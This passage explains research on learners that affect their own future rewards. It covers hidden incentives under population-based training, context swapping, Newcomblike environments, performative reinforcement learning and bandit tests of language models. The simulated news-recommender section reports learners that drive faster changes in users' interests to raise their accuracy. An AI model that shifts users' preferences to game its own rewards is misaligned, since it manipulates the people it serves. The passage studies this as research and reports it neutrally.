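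A further experiment added population-based training, in which several learners train in parallel and copies of the best 20% regularly replace the worst 20%. The procedure also varies settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, although each still learned only from its current reward.

Krueger and colleagues proposed two reasons for this. If selection is based on rewards over many rounds, learners that cooperate do better and get copied. Selection also favored cooperation when it happened after every round, likely because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous round too, so its latest reward tends to be higher.

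The correlation can also affect a single learner. Krueger and colleagues ran a single Q-learner that gave no weight to future rewards and chose at random on a tenth of rounds. In three of five runs, it cooperated about 80–90% of the time. When a learner mostly repeats its previous choice, its estimate for cooperating comes mainly from cooperating after cooperation, which pays 0, and its estimate for defecting comes mainly from defecting after defection, which pays −0.5. This offsets the immediate advantage of defecting, and in those three runs the two estimates stayed close together. Sakai and Fukai's example doesn't have this correlation because its choices are independent.

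To hide the incentive again, the researchers moved the learners between copies of the environment, a method they called context swapping. A learner that cooperates then improves the next reward of whichever learner takes its place. Context swapping reduced cooperation to near the level seen in ordinary training, although small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

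Context swapping didn't work well in the simulated news recommender. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also caused faster changes in users' interests and in who used the service. The extra change appeared only in learners with more than 60% accuracy. The simulation's rules guaranteed that recommendations would change users, so it can't show how large the effect would be on a real news site. It does show that changing the training method, without changing the reward, can make a learner exploit its effects on its own later rewards.

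### When the environment responds to the learner's policy

The rewards in these tasks depend on what the learner has done, but in other cases rewards depend on what others expect the learner to do. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of self-driving cars. If a company tests a careful driving style on randomly chosen days, other drivers don't know which days those are and treat the car normally. If the car always drives carefully, other drivers learn to cut in front of it. The test therefore underestimates the drawbacks of always driving carefully.

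Bell and colleagues studied algorithms that estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the best. They proved that if such a learner settles on a policy (a set of choice probabilities), the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action the learner still uses is at least as good as any other, given that the learner follows that policy. For learners that may stop exploring some actions, they proved only that the actions still in use must have equal value.

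Bell and colleagues did not discuss the matching law, but the weaker condition has the same form as the equal-returns condition. Sakai and Fukai's example fits this framework if the learner ignores its last choice. The two options then return 1 − p and 0.4 − 0.2p, where p is the probability of choosing option 1, and the only ratifiable policy is to choose option 1 on 75% of trials.

Their best-known example is a version of Newcomb's problem. A learner can take one closed box, or take that box and a second one that always contains 5. The closed box contains 10 with a probability equal to the learner's probability of taking only that box. Whatever the policy, taking both boxes yields 5 more on average than taking one, so always taking both is the only ratifiable policy. It yields 5, while always taking only the closed box would yield 10. Unlike in Sakai and Fukai's example, remembering past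 choices doesn't help here, because the closed box's contents depend on the policy.

A ratifiable policy can also be the best one. In another example, a person must choose between two cities while Death, who can predict the person's policy, waits in one of them. With the payoffs Bell and colleagues used, a learner does best by going to Aleppo two thirds of the time and otherwise staying in Damascus. The two cities then have equal value, so this policy is also the ratifiable one. Learners that chose based on the difference between the cities' estimated values reliably found this policy if they became more decisive slowly enough.

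Some learners never settle on a policy, so matching isn't guaranteed even when a matching policy exists. In the symmetric version, the only ratifiable policy is an even split, which a learner can't maintain if it always takes the option with the higher estimate, apart from occasional exploration. Bell and colleagues also found that learners kept cycling in a version of rock-paper-scissors with a heavy penalty for losing.

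### Algorithms that count their effect on the environment

Researchers have since developed algorithms that account for how a learner's policy changes its environment, which the standard ones leave out. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies environments that respond in this way. A policy is "performatively stable" if it is the best response to the environment it produces, and "performatively optimal" if it earns the most after the environment has responded. In one example, always choosing action *b* is stable, but choosing action *a* 25% of the time earns more.

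The matching point in Sakai and Fukai's example is stable in this sense. At 75%, both options yield 0.25, so if those rewards stayed fixed, no other division of choices would yield more. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* also proves that, under certain assumptions about how the environment changes, a learner that repeatedly finds the best policy for the current environment reaches a stable policy. The proof uses a slightly modified reward.

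In *Performative Policy Gradient*, Basu, Das and colleagues (2025) changed the slope that the learner follows to account for environments that shift with the policy. They describe their algorithm as the first of its kind to do so. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) develops another method for reaching the optimal policy instead of a stable one. Both methods account for the policy's effect on the environment, just as keeping the payoff effect accounts for how choices change the payoffs of Sakai and Fukai's two options.

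In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) followed up on Bell's work more directly. Their agent keeps a set of possible models of the environment, including ones in which rewards depend on its policy, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result. In Newcomb's problem, the agent took only the closed box. This was a proof of concept for simple problems without states. The method works partly because the agent's models allow for a predictor, whereas an animal on VI schedules must learn for itself how its choices affect its rewards.

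### Do language models match?

Language models learn to produce text from large amounts of writing, and developers often train them further with rewards. No published experiment seems to have tested one on concurrent VI schedules. The nearest evidence comes from bandit tasks, in which a model repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain payoffs.

*TextBandit* (2025) gives models between two and five options and tells them in words whether each choice earned a token. With two options, one earns a token 65% of the time and the other 30%. These probabilities never change, so the task can't distinguish matching from maximizing.

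*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) tested versions of DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT on two options, X and Y. When both were rewarded equally often, the models almost always chose X first, and early wins led them to keep choosing it. At the least random setting, Gemini 2.5 chose X on 61% of trials on average, with a standard deviation of 0.44 between runs, compared with 0.18 for people. Gemini's standard deviation would have been about 0.49 if every run had stuck to a single option, so most of its runs must have strongly favored one option.

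These runs are consistent with the matching law, because any division of choices satisfies it when both options are equally likely to be rewarded each time they are chosen. The models earned about as much as they would have by choosing at random. When one option was clearly better, they mostly stayed with it and rarely checked the other. On VI schedules, that habit would miss the rewards that build up on the neglected option. A model might behave differently if it were told that rewards could build up, or if it inferred this itself.

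In other tasks, payoffs change over time. *Cross-Centaur* (2026), a study of language models that predict human choices, includes a "restless" bandit in which four options may get better or worse over 50 choices. The instructions warn that the options may change but don't say that the player's choices cause the changes. The study scores models on how well they predict what people chose, so a good score is evidence about people's choices more than about how a model would divide its own.

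More specific claims about language models are inferences from the mathematics. If developers reward a model for the outcome of a whole conversation and credit every choice in it, the model should learn to account for how its early choices affect later rewards in that conversation. If it gets no credit for effects on later conversations, Sakai and Fukai's result suggests that training would not account for those effects, just as it doesn't for Krueger's learners before selection is added.

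After training, a model's choices can still depend on its input text, which may include a record of its earlier choices and rewards. That record could give it the information it needs to alternate or to time its visits, but the existing bandit tasks don't show whether it would.
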